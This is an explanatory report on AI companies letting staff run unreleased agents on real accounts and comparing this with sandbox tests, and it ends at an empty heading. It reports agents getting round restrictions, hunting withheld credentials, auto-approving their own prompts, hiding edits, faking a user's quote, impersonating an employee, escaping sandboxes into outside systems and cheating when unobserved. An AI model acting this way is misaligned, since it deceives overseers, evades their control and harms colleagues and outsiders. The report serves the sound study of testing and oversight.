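# Staff Testing of Early AI Agents on Real Accounts and Data

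## Testing an agent on the accounts of the people who build it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or send mail. Companies that develop agents often let employees use a new version for their normal work before customers get it. An engineer might start an unreleased agent on a work laptop where they are already signed in to mail, the code repository and the company's cloud account, and ask it to find out why last night's build failed. The agent reads the code, pulls logs from the cloud account, searches the mailbox to find out who last changed the configuration, and writes to that colleague. It needs no new account or special permission because it uses the engineer's login, and the message arrives under the engineer's name.

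Dogfooding is the software industry's term for a company's staff using its unreleased product for their own work. The engineer in the example has also given the agent live credentials, meaning passwords, tokens or sessions that open real accounts and systems. The usual alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting real systems. Developers use both, and staff often get an agent while its sandbox tests are still immature.

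Staff may receive an unfinished version of the model. Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during and after training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, reports most test results for the final snapshot but describes some behaviour that staff saw only in earlier ones.

The broader term is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Taken literally, this definition would stop applying once customers get the same model, even if staff kept using it in the same way. It is more useful to define internal deployment as the use of an AI system inside the company that develops it, with or without a public release. Some models are never released publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic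 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal system, "Model 2", that Anthropic has no plans to ship.

### Where dogfooding comes from

The word "dogfooding" comes from Microsoft in the 1980s. GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, drawing on a podcast interview with the former Microsoft executive Paul Maritz, reports that Jim Harris, the company's first head of sales to computer makers, liked to end presentations by asking whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Harris had probably taken the image from Alpo television advertisements, in which the actor Lorne Greene said he fed the product to his own dogs. Maritz was then running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers. In 1988 (the year given in Coding Horror's *The Ultimate Dogfooding Story*), he sent the test manager Brian Valentine an email headed "Eating our own Dogfood", which said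 that if the product had no users, the team would have to become its users. Valentine set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the word spread through Microsoft and then the industry.

Much of the appeal comes from LAN Manager's problem, which was that a product without customers produces no complaints. A team that uses its own product gets complaints on the first day, from people who sit near the programmers and can show them the fault. The tasks are realistic because nobody had to invent them. The programmers also lose time to their own bugs, which gives them a stronger incentive to fix them than a stranger's bug report would. GeekWire also cites pride, since a team that avoids its own software can hardly recommend it to anyone else.

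Programmers who dogfood a product know how it is supposed to work and use it that way, so the test is better when the sales and accounts departments use the product too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, spread from engineers to the rest of the staff. Codex reached majority use in the legal, finance and recruiting departments around April 2026, and the average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their AI output with it, counted in tokens (the small units of text that a model generates). This gives the company a more varied test. It presumably also gives the agent access to contracts and job applications, whereas a programmer's agent would mostly have handled code.

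### Neighbouring practices

Several other ways of trying out an agent look similar from a distance, and the evidence that they produce is of a different kind.

In red-teaming, testers design situations to provoke the agent into misbehaving. Before Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff, security specialists pressed it to steal the company's most sensitive files, and it refused. An engineer who asks the agent to fix a broken build wants it to succeed, so a failure there is some evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody is provoking it.

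Outside beta testers use the same unreleased version as staff. Anthropic shared earlier versions of Mythos Preview with some external pilot users, who may well have connected their own real systems. In dogfooding, the company that can fix the agent also owns the accounts, at least on paper. It can revoke an employee's access and read the logs the same morning, but with an outside tester it has to ask first.

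A sandboxed evaluation gives an agent a set task in an artificial environment and scores the result. Anthropic's research on agent autonomy, quoted on the website Ftrain, contrasts this with real use. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that a model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because METR's figure measures the difficulty of the task and Anthropic's measures how long the model ran. It also notes that METR's setting has "no human interaction and no real-world consequences", whereas in practice the model stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. Such an evaluation measures what an agent can do, but gives much less idea of what happens between an agent and a busy person with a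 full mailbox.

Ordinary use of a finished agent is the easiest of these to confuse with dogfooding, because the same person can do both at the same desk with the same login. A company lawyer who uses the version customers already have is just using it for work. That version has been through whatever checks the company requires before a release, and thousands of outsiders are running into its faults at the same time.

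### Three hard cases

An AI lab employee tried another maker's agent on a personal email account, and the agent deleted messages from the inbox. The trial drew attention because of the employee's job, but it was not dogfooding, since the employer had not built the agent, the employee had no more influence over its next version than any other customer, and the mailbox was private. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how AI companies test their products, though it is decent evidence about what an agent can do to a mailbox, because the credentials were live. If the computer had also been logged in to the employer's systems, the employer would have shared the risk without having run a test.

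*An evaluation reaches the internet by mistake.* The testers believe that the agent is in a sandbox, but the sandbox is missing or incomplete. The incidents of July 2026, in which agents under evaluation got into other organisations' systems, belong in this category. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe the year's loss-of-control incidents as "all originating in internal deployment". That is defensible on the definition that Stix and colleagues use, since a model under test inside the company is available only to its developer. But no employee had given the agent a login to do work for them, so these were not cases of dogfooding. Counting them as such would overstate how often staff use goes wrong. It would also obscure the different remedies, since evaluations need better isolation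 and employees' agents need narrower access.

*A released agent runs on a new snapshot.* Staff keep using a product that is already on sale, with the same menus and permission settings, but an unreleased model now decides what the agent does next. This is probably the most common form of dogfooding at AI companies. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early snapshots therefore ran inside coding tools with options such as auto mode, in which an automatic check handles many of the approvals that a user would otherwise give. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a 24-hour review before giving staff access on February 24, 2026.

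A small update does not always make a model a new product, but Anthropic's own record is a reason for caution. Nearly all of the significant incidents that the company saw in internal use of Mythos Preview, and all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. If behaviour can change that much between snapshots of one model, a good record with the last snapshot is weak evidence about the next, yet employees' habits of trust carry over to the new snapshot whether or not they should.

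### How much of this goes on

In 2025, Stix and colleagues quoted a statement in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, that the public knew very little about internal deployment. The companies have since published some figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as Pistillo and colleagues quote it, reports that approximately 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company at any one time in August 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by the same month agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Besides writing code, these agents take part in Slack, the office chat system, and schedule meetings.

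Agent use at OpenAI has grown just as steeply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours for each eight-hour day, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation daily at the prices customers pay. Pistillo and colleagues put the ratio at 5.7 agent workdays per human workday in November.

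They also estimate that Anthropic generates roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform alone. They base this on the company's monitoring software, which flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand.

The figures do not separate unreleased versions from released ones. Many of the 30,000 agents may have been running on models that any customer could buy, so the number is only an upper limit on dogfooding at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can say how far below it the true figure lies. The two companies' ratios are also not comparable, since one covers interactive use by employees and the other covers the runtime of agents in a research department. The figures do show how large a workplace a new snapshot enters. Microsoft's LAN Manager team had to talk colleagues into using the product, whereas staff at an AI company already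 use agents all day, with their accounts connected. If a new snapshot goes to everyone at once, its first day of staff use can be larger than many products' public launch.

### When the product acts

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* briefly describes how the company's staff have worked with AI. Between 2023 and 2025, they asked chatbots for snippets of code and copied the answers into a text editor. They then used agents that wrote and edited files themselves. Today's agents also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. When staff copied code by hand, a person handled every piece of output before it had any effect and could ignore a wrong answer.

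A bug in an agent shows up as an action the agent takes. Anthropic's *System Card* describes two such actions by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one case, an employee wanted help preparing code-related material, and the model posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not intended. In the other, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and it stopped all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

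The people who tested LAN Manager on their own machines also took a risk, because a fault in a network server can destroy files. But a conventional program has a fixed list of operations, which its testers can at least find out. An agent chooses its own steps from everything the login allows. The engineer who asked about a failed build has, in effect, also tested whether the agent will write to a colleague, restart a server or delete a log that looked unimportant, without having thought of these as part of the test.

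This weakens parts of the old case for dogfooding. Fast feedback depends on somebody noticing the fault, and Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Realistic tasks involve real files and recipients, which an agent's mistakes can affect. Makers do not always suffer their own bugs either. The researcher who wanted to stop a single evaluation presumably lost very little by the mistake, while colleagues who had asked the agent for nothing lost their running jobs. Anthropic adjusted the training of later versions with such behaviour in mind, as dogfooding is meant to allow, but those colleagues had still lost the computing time.

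## How a sandbox differs from a working account

A sandbox could have caught the mistake that stopped those colleagues' running jobs only if whoever built the test had thought to include other people's jobs. A working account already contains things like that because people have been using it for years.

Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the conditions of real use that affect an agent's behaviour. The layout of a mail program makes no difference to an agent that reads mail through typed commands, but the number of messages can. Containment is how well the environment keeps the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats the two as separate assumptions behind any claim that a test result will hold in real use. It limits the claim to what the weakest piece of necessary evidence supports, so perfect isolation cannot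 make up for a poor imitation of the mailbox.

Making a test environment more realistic often makes it less contained. A mailbox of ten invented messages on a machine with no network is isolated but unrealistic. A full copy of an employee's mailbox is more realistic, but if the machine can still send mail, the agent could email real people. The working account itself is completely realistic, and only the login's permissions limit what the agent can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used this access against real systems.

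### Larger, older data and longer sessions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected a real inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. This is the mailbox trial described earlier as a hard case. The account below comes from posts by Yue that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on a blog.

Yue had first used the agent on a "toy inbox", telling it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for permission. That worked well, and Yue then gave it the same instruction for the real inbox, which was far larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the software around the model replaces the older part with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait got lost in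 the process.

The agent then started deleting emails. A screenshot shows it preparing to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. It is unclear how much mail Yue lost. Yue's post describes the agent deleting the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete emails".

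Compaction is a plausible cause of the first deletion, since it could have removed an earlier instruction, but confirming this would take a full log of the session. It does not explain the failure to follow the orders to stop, which were the newest messages in the session. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model until a running series of commands had ended, but this is unclear from Yue's posts.

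If Yue is right about the cause, more trials on the toy inbox would not have revealed the failure, because that inbox never filled the context and so never triggered compaction. The trials would only have tested whether the agent obeys an instruction it can still read.

Long sessions cause trouble even when the mailbox is small. The software around a model can keep only some of the text in context, and may drop the oldest text, summarise it or store it for later retrieval. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the same model can succeed while key observations remain in its context and fail once they are gone. Few tests would show this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents in the physical world, cites a survey which found that most agent benchmarks reset the agent's state between tasks. An employee's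 agent may instead keep notes from one day to the next, and a misunderstanding can stay in those notes for days.

Old data also contains contradictions. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a simulated Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records, 15 of which were duplicates that disagreed with the originals. The agent had to email a quarterly update to clients who met three conditions, including consent to marketing. When nobody pressured it, the agent searched on all three conditions every time. But in each run it emailed one to five people, about a tenth of the recipients, whose eligibility the firm could not have proved because a duplicate record contradicted the one the agent had used. This could not have happened with consistent records. Voroshilov's firm was itself a sandbox, so test builders can add such contradictions, but they first have to know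 what real records look like.

### Vague requests, shared systems and people who answer

People who write test tasks usually have to define success exactly so they can score the result, whereas people at work type a sentence between meetings. Voroshilov tested how much the missing detail matters. A simulated manager sent the agent six increasingly impatient messages asking for a larger audience. When the agent's standing instructions listed the three eligibility conditions, it wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions described only its role, helping with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. In the worst run it contacted 220 people, although only 14 contacts in the database were eligible.

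The main experiment used one DeepSeek model and a very insistent manager, so these rates are a poor guide to how often another company's agent would fail. The comparison is still informative because the model, data and pressure were the same in both setups. What a test counts also matters. Even with the conditions written down, the agent ran at least one search that ignored one of them in all 15 runs. A test that checked only sent mail would have missed most of these violations.

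An agent's error rate can also depend on the language of the request. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the error rate of GPT-5, now an old model, rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests were in Chinese instead of English. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English. Tests run only in English would not reveal this problem, but it might appear as soon as an agent starts work in an international company's mailbox.

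Sandboxes also tend to give each run its own machine, so an agent that uses up the disk or ties up the build queue inconveniences no one. When an agent does this on a shared system, other people notice. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that in early July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI overloaded a file repository connected to their sandbox and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated the outage and discovered that the agents had compromised the repository.

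In ordinary office work, things also fail. Liu and colleagues list timeouts, incomplete answers from a service and several tools that seem to do the same job. An agent that has used only working tools has never had to choose between reporting that it is stuck and finding another route. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), agents often look for other ways to finish an evaluation when its target is offline or the task is impossible, which makes them more likely to exceed its scope. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to check beforehand that each task can be solved. That is sensible for a security test, but it removes a condition that employees' agents routinely face, such as a refused login or a server that is down for maintenance.

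A sandbox also usually has no one to answer the agent's messages. In Voroshilov's simulation, sending a message added a line to a log and returned a report of success. Testers could count the recipients but could not learn whether they would complain, forward the message or act on it. A real colleague who receives a confident but mistaken message about a broken build may revert the wrong change within minutes, and the agent then has to deal with a situation it helped create.

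### Effects that settle late

On a working account, a command can return success before the change has taken effect. For example, a mail server may accept a message that bounces an hour later, or an administrator may remove someone's access while that person's open session keeps working until it expires. In many simulators, the change is complete as soon as the command returns.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured this difference with smart-home lights, where a failure does no harm. They ran matching scenarios in a simulator and on real devices, with a camera pointed at the lights. They first checked that the camera could distinguish on from off in that day's lighting, and discarded sessions in which it could not. For each trial, they compared the software's report with the camera's recording shortly after the command and again once everything had settled.

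All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but the camera showed 42 failures, about one for every six trials, each lasting less than a second. In five pilot trials, the system checked a lamp a tenth of a second after the command to turn it off. All five passed in the simulator, but the camera showed the lamp still on. When the researchers checked again after the lamp had settled, all five passed.

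A slight delay in a lamp turning off is harmless in itself, but it can mislead an agent that checks the result of one step before choosing the next. Some delays are much longer. A television in the same study kept reporting its old state for at least about 160 seconds after it was switched on from outside the system. A second simulator did not help find the errors, because it agreed with the first on every case that both covered. Two simulators can share an assumption, such as that actions take effect instantly, and their agreement is then little evidence that they are accurate.

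### Fifty real tasks, re-created

The obvious solution is to build a more realistic sandbox. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic one can currently be made. The study used Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer system for the model under test. The researchers then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated session and one from a real session, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the simulated transcript. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

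They tried two improvements. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the most lifelike. The other method, called DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, so the model receives genuine instructions and tool descriptions.

A scenario can look fake because it is dramatic. Many of the coding tests gave the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage a competitor, which seldom comes up in normal work. The researchers therefore also took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, let the auditor improvise the rest, and compared the result with the original. The best single method still won less than 20% of comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and combining the methods did not help. Since the task was the same in both versions,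 the remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings.

This measure relies on verdicts from models, which the researchers did not check against human judgments. A model that can pick out the fake when comparing two transcripts may also not notice anything in the middle of a task, or may behave no differently if it does. But in the main tests, realism changed what the audits found. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, because the realistic scenarios no longer provoked them. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals during long tasks. The shorter, cruder tests had given it less opportunity to do either. Both behaviors would matter a great deal to a company about to connect an agent to its staff's accounts.

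### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that leading models often recognise when they are being tested, and that this weakens the safety conclusions a test can support.

Models do not always mention such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic also looks for awareness with tools that read the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this method linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether the awareness made the model behave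 better or worse, or by how much.

A model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found some evidence for this. In an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

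A larger comparison suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. For instance, an agent that thinks a blocked path is a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

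A sandbox result can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and the size of the error varies between models. Real accounts should look less like tests, since they are full of detail that nobody would bother to invent. But an employee who starts a session by saying that it is a test of the new model removes much of this advantage.

A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's own incident when it took action against people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations, and the model again frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise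 evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model appears to know it is in one.

### What sandboxes do better

Yue could not restore the inbox to its earlier state and repeat the evening with a different instruction, but Voroshilov could replay the manager's messages 15 times, change a few words and replay them another 15 times. Without these repeated runs, Voroshilov could not have told whether the vague wording or bad luck had caused the breaches.

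Matched conditions matter most when a company wants to compare two snapshots. If one engineer tries the old snapshot on a quiet mailbox and another tries the new one on a chaotic mailbox, the company learns very little about which is better. Zhu and colleagues compare controlled tests to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same airflow. The measurements are valid for that airflow but do not guarantee how either wing will behave in a storm. They also compare two web research benchmarks, BrowseComp, where results depend on what the live web contains that day, and BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every model the same fixed collection of documents.

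Sandboxes can also become more realistic. In the main experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, critique refinement raised the win rate from 10% to 26% on Sonnet 4.6, though only from 2% to 7% on the more capable Opus 4.8. The more realistic audits also strayed further from the behaviour they were meant to test. The same paper describes methods that begin with recordings of real sessions and have a new model take over partway through. One of these produced rates of evaluation awareness close to those in real use. Shadow runs, a similar method, record what an agent proposes to do with real inputs without carrying any of it out.

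Robotics researchers have gone further in checking simulations against reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes simulated reconstructions of real equipment whose results correlate strongly with real trials. It also describes SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. The simulated trials make the estimate more precise only if they predict the real outcomes, and they added nothing where the correlation was low. Zhan and colleagues found that their simulator's false passes followed a pattern, and a profile built from earlier trials predicted them better than a simple baseline in all 11 test sessions. Both methods need some real trials, and careful staff use is one way to get them for an office agent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment among the company's methods.

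### Real services with accounts made for the test

A company can also give an agent new accounts on real services. The mail server, delays and correspondents are then real, but the mailbox doesn't belong to a real person. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this in February 2026 for *Agents of Chaos*. They ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them their own ProtonMail addresses and access to a private server on the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, trying to make them fail, and the team counted at least ten significant security breaches.

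Some of the most useful findings came from ordinary work. The team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when a message needed no further reply. Fixing this took several days of revising the instructions. The agent would probably have passed a test that presented each message once and then ended. In several other cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

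In another case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a made-up secret and later asked it to delete the related email. The agent's setup was incomplete and, by accident, lacked a tool for deleting email. The agent looked for alternatives and offered to reset its whole email account. The researcher agreed, and the reset cut off the agent's access to its own mail. If the agent had been using live credentials, it could have reset the owner's working mailbox.

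The study shows that such failures occur, but not how often, because the participants were trying to cause them. The team also gave the agents unrestricted command access and departed from OpenClaw's security advice. The new accounts lacked some of what makes a working account difficult, such as ten-year-old threads and replies that someone's job depends on. The containment was only partial, because an agent with a real email address can write to anyone. At the start, the agents received only the names of people in the laboratory and had to find their addresses. Some did not find the right ones, and an email sent to a wrong address could have reached a stranger.

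### Sandboxes that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which a sandbox had failed to contain an agent, which the comparisons so far assume it does. These cases occurred during evaluations of hacking skill, not staff use.

According to Axios, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the file repository connected to their sandbox and eventually used the repository's internet connection to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and resumed training. Two days later, the agents were coordinating again by another route. OpenAI did not connect its evaluation with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about credentials its own investigation had found.

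Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models did not have to break out of a test environment, because the outside partner that built all the evaluations had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic had announced three of the cases in July, and found the fourth, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A check of recent evaluations in its own sandboxes turned up further configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

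Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* mentions similar trouble at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and quotes the head of a security company whose prototype escaped onto other networks in 2019.

These cases are a poor guide to how often an office agent would do such things, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models were working on security problems that reward persistence, and Anthropic's ran without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products. The cases do show that a sandbox run can harm outsiders too, and that a false description of the test can add to the risk. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It now asks evaluators to tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, an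 instruction that still makes sense if somebody has left the connection open.

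## What staff use found that earlier tests had missed

The best-documented comparison between tests and staff use is for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran a concentrated set of tests just before it gave staff access to the model, and later published an account of what those tests missed.

Early results suggested an unusually large jump in ability for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was worried that the model could damage its internal systems, so it departed from its usual practice and introduced the 24-hour review mentioned earlier. During the review, the company kept the first usable version out of agent tools such as Claude Code and gave access only to a small group of testers. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from a security think tank, calls this review an important and overlooked detail.

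### Twenty-four hours of tests

Specialists in model behaviour, model internals and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. One was a larger than usual run of Anthropic's automated audit, which works much like Petri. The team repeated the audit while suppressing the internal signals that accompany a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Other tests measured how well the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much reasoning it could do without writing it down. The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. The red-teaming described earlier took place in the same 24 hours.

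In the test closest to staff use, the team took a week of prompts that employees had sent to coding agents, replayed them to the new model, and had monitoring software check its responses.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block. But the tests had produced some warnings. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also misrepresented its own work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or handing in mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

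### Six weeks of staff use

Anthropic gave staff the model on February 24 and published the system card on April 7. By then the company had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including the two described earlier. In one, the model publicly posted an employee's material, and in the other it stopped everyone's evaluations. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model had to bypass a restriction to do either. It seems to have used access it already had, so a test of its skill at evading safeguards would not have revealed the problem.

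In other incidents the model got round restrictions. When it had no login for Slack or the code-hosting service GitHub, it sometimes searched the machine for one. In several cases early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One early version started a second agent and arranged for a script to answer that agent's approval prompts, which let a user allow or refuse an action. Another, told to take only read-only actions, tried to post a comment on GitHub with a false note that this was a dry run. When a safeguard refused the command, the model claimed the attempt had been an accident.

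Anthropic published upper limits for how often its monitoring picked up such behaviour:

| Behaviour in monitored internal use | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a restriction | below 0.01% |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | below 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | below 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | below 0.0002% |

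A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session contains many. The limit of 0.01% is one in 10,000, and 0.0002% is one in 500,000. If an employee's agents produced 1,000 completions a day, an attempt to get round a restriction could happen about every ten days at the upper limit. In the data transfer cases, the model tried to show confidential information to employees by putting it on web pages that outsiders could also open. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in the transcripts.

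The most dramatic episode in the card came from a behavioural test, not from staff use. A simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The episode is good evidence of what the model could do when told to escape, but poor evidence of how often an employee's agent would try. Early versions also planted security flaws in software they were inspecting and presented them as discoveries, but only inside a sandbox.

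The cover-ups are harder to classify because Anthropic places them in "internal testing", which could mean evaluations or ordinary staff use. In one case, the model came across the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then took care that its own answer was not suspiciously accurate, which sounds like a test question. In another, it edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. That could easily have happened in an employee's repository. The rates in the table may also mix the two kinds of use, since Anthropic says in its June card for the next model, Mythos 5, that its monitoring covers evaluation transcripts as well as ordinary staff traffic.

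### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic concluded in its retrospective that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agent sessions, the team's main concern. The company gives three reasons. First, its automated auditor has trouble simulating very long sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that finding it takes many transcripts. Second, limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of work the model was used for. Third, the team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

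Anthropic could fix much of this with more time and better tools. It plans to rehearse the tests on earlier snapshots and run more of them inside the coding tools that staff use. The restriction on access is harder to fix, because the variety comes from giving many people access, which the review was meant to postpone.

The replay should have supplied some of the missing variety. Anthropic does not explain why it didn't, but reports that staff often gave Mythos Preview more permissions than earlier models and checked on it less. A week of recorded prompts reflects the work people trusted the previous model to do. Once they had a better model, they probably gave it harder jobs, for which no recordings existed. If that is right, replay will find less than staff use does whenever a new model is much more capable than the last.

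The same change in use helps explain an odd result. On every assessment that isolated a model's tendencies, all the versions of Mythos Preview that staff used appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A test that gives both models the same task measures how careful they are, but not the added risk when people use the newer model for more dangerous work.

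### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic adjusted the training at several points. It considers the final version greatly improved and has found no clear case of that version covering something up. After monitoring turned up the web pages with confidential information, the company added automated checks and network controls against such transfers.

Researchers also built a test from real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. They cut each session off just before that action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next step. Mythos Preview was destructive less often than Opus 4.6, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Both models were destructive less than half the time, even with the full context that had led to the original mistake. In a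 separate test with a simulated computer system, the final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs.

This is decent evidence of improvement, but finding no clear cover-ups in the final version could partly be luck. Monitoring had found them in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts from earlier versions. Staff also reported that the final version still pressed on past obstacles when it should have waited for a person.

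Besides the problems found through staff use, Anthropic corrected some that it spotted during training. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also noticed the model adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty.

### Later models

Anthropic promised to repeat the pre-release review for staff with future models. Neither the June card for Mythos 5 nor the September card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on such a review or mentions findings from one in its account of internal use. Anthropic may well have repeated the review without publishing the results, but outsiders can't judge from the cards whether a second review caught more than the first.

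Both cards report what monitoring found in internal use. Anthropic says Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. Employees and outside pilot users also complained that, in rare cases, Mythos 5 mistakenly treated a risky action as one a user had requested or approved.

A similar problem appeared in the next model. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user. In another, an employee had told it to post a code review. When a second agent refused to post the review without direct orders, Fable 5.1 started a new agent, claimed to be the employee, and said it had written the review personally. An automatic check blocked the command. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 probably got around restrictions less often than Mythos 5, but may have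 been somewhat more likely to misrepresent a user's wishes when instructing other agents.

### The argument for early staff use

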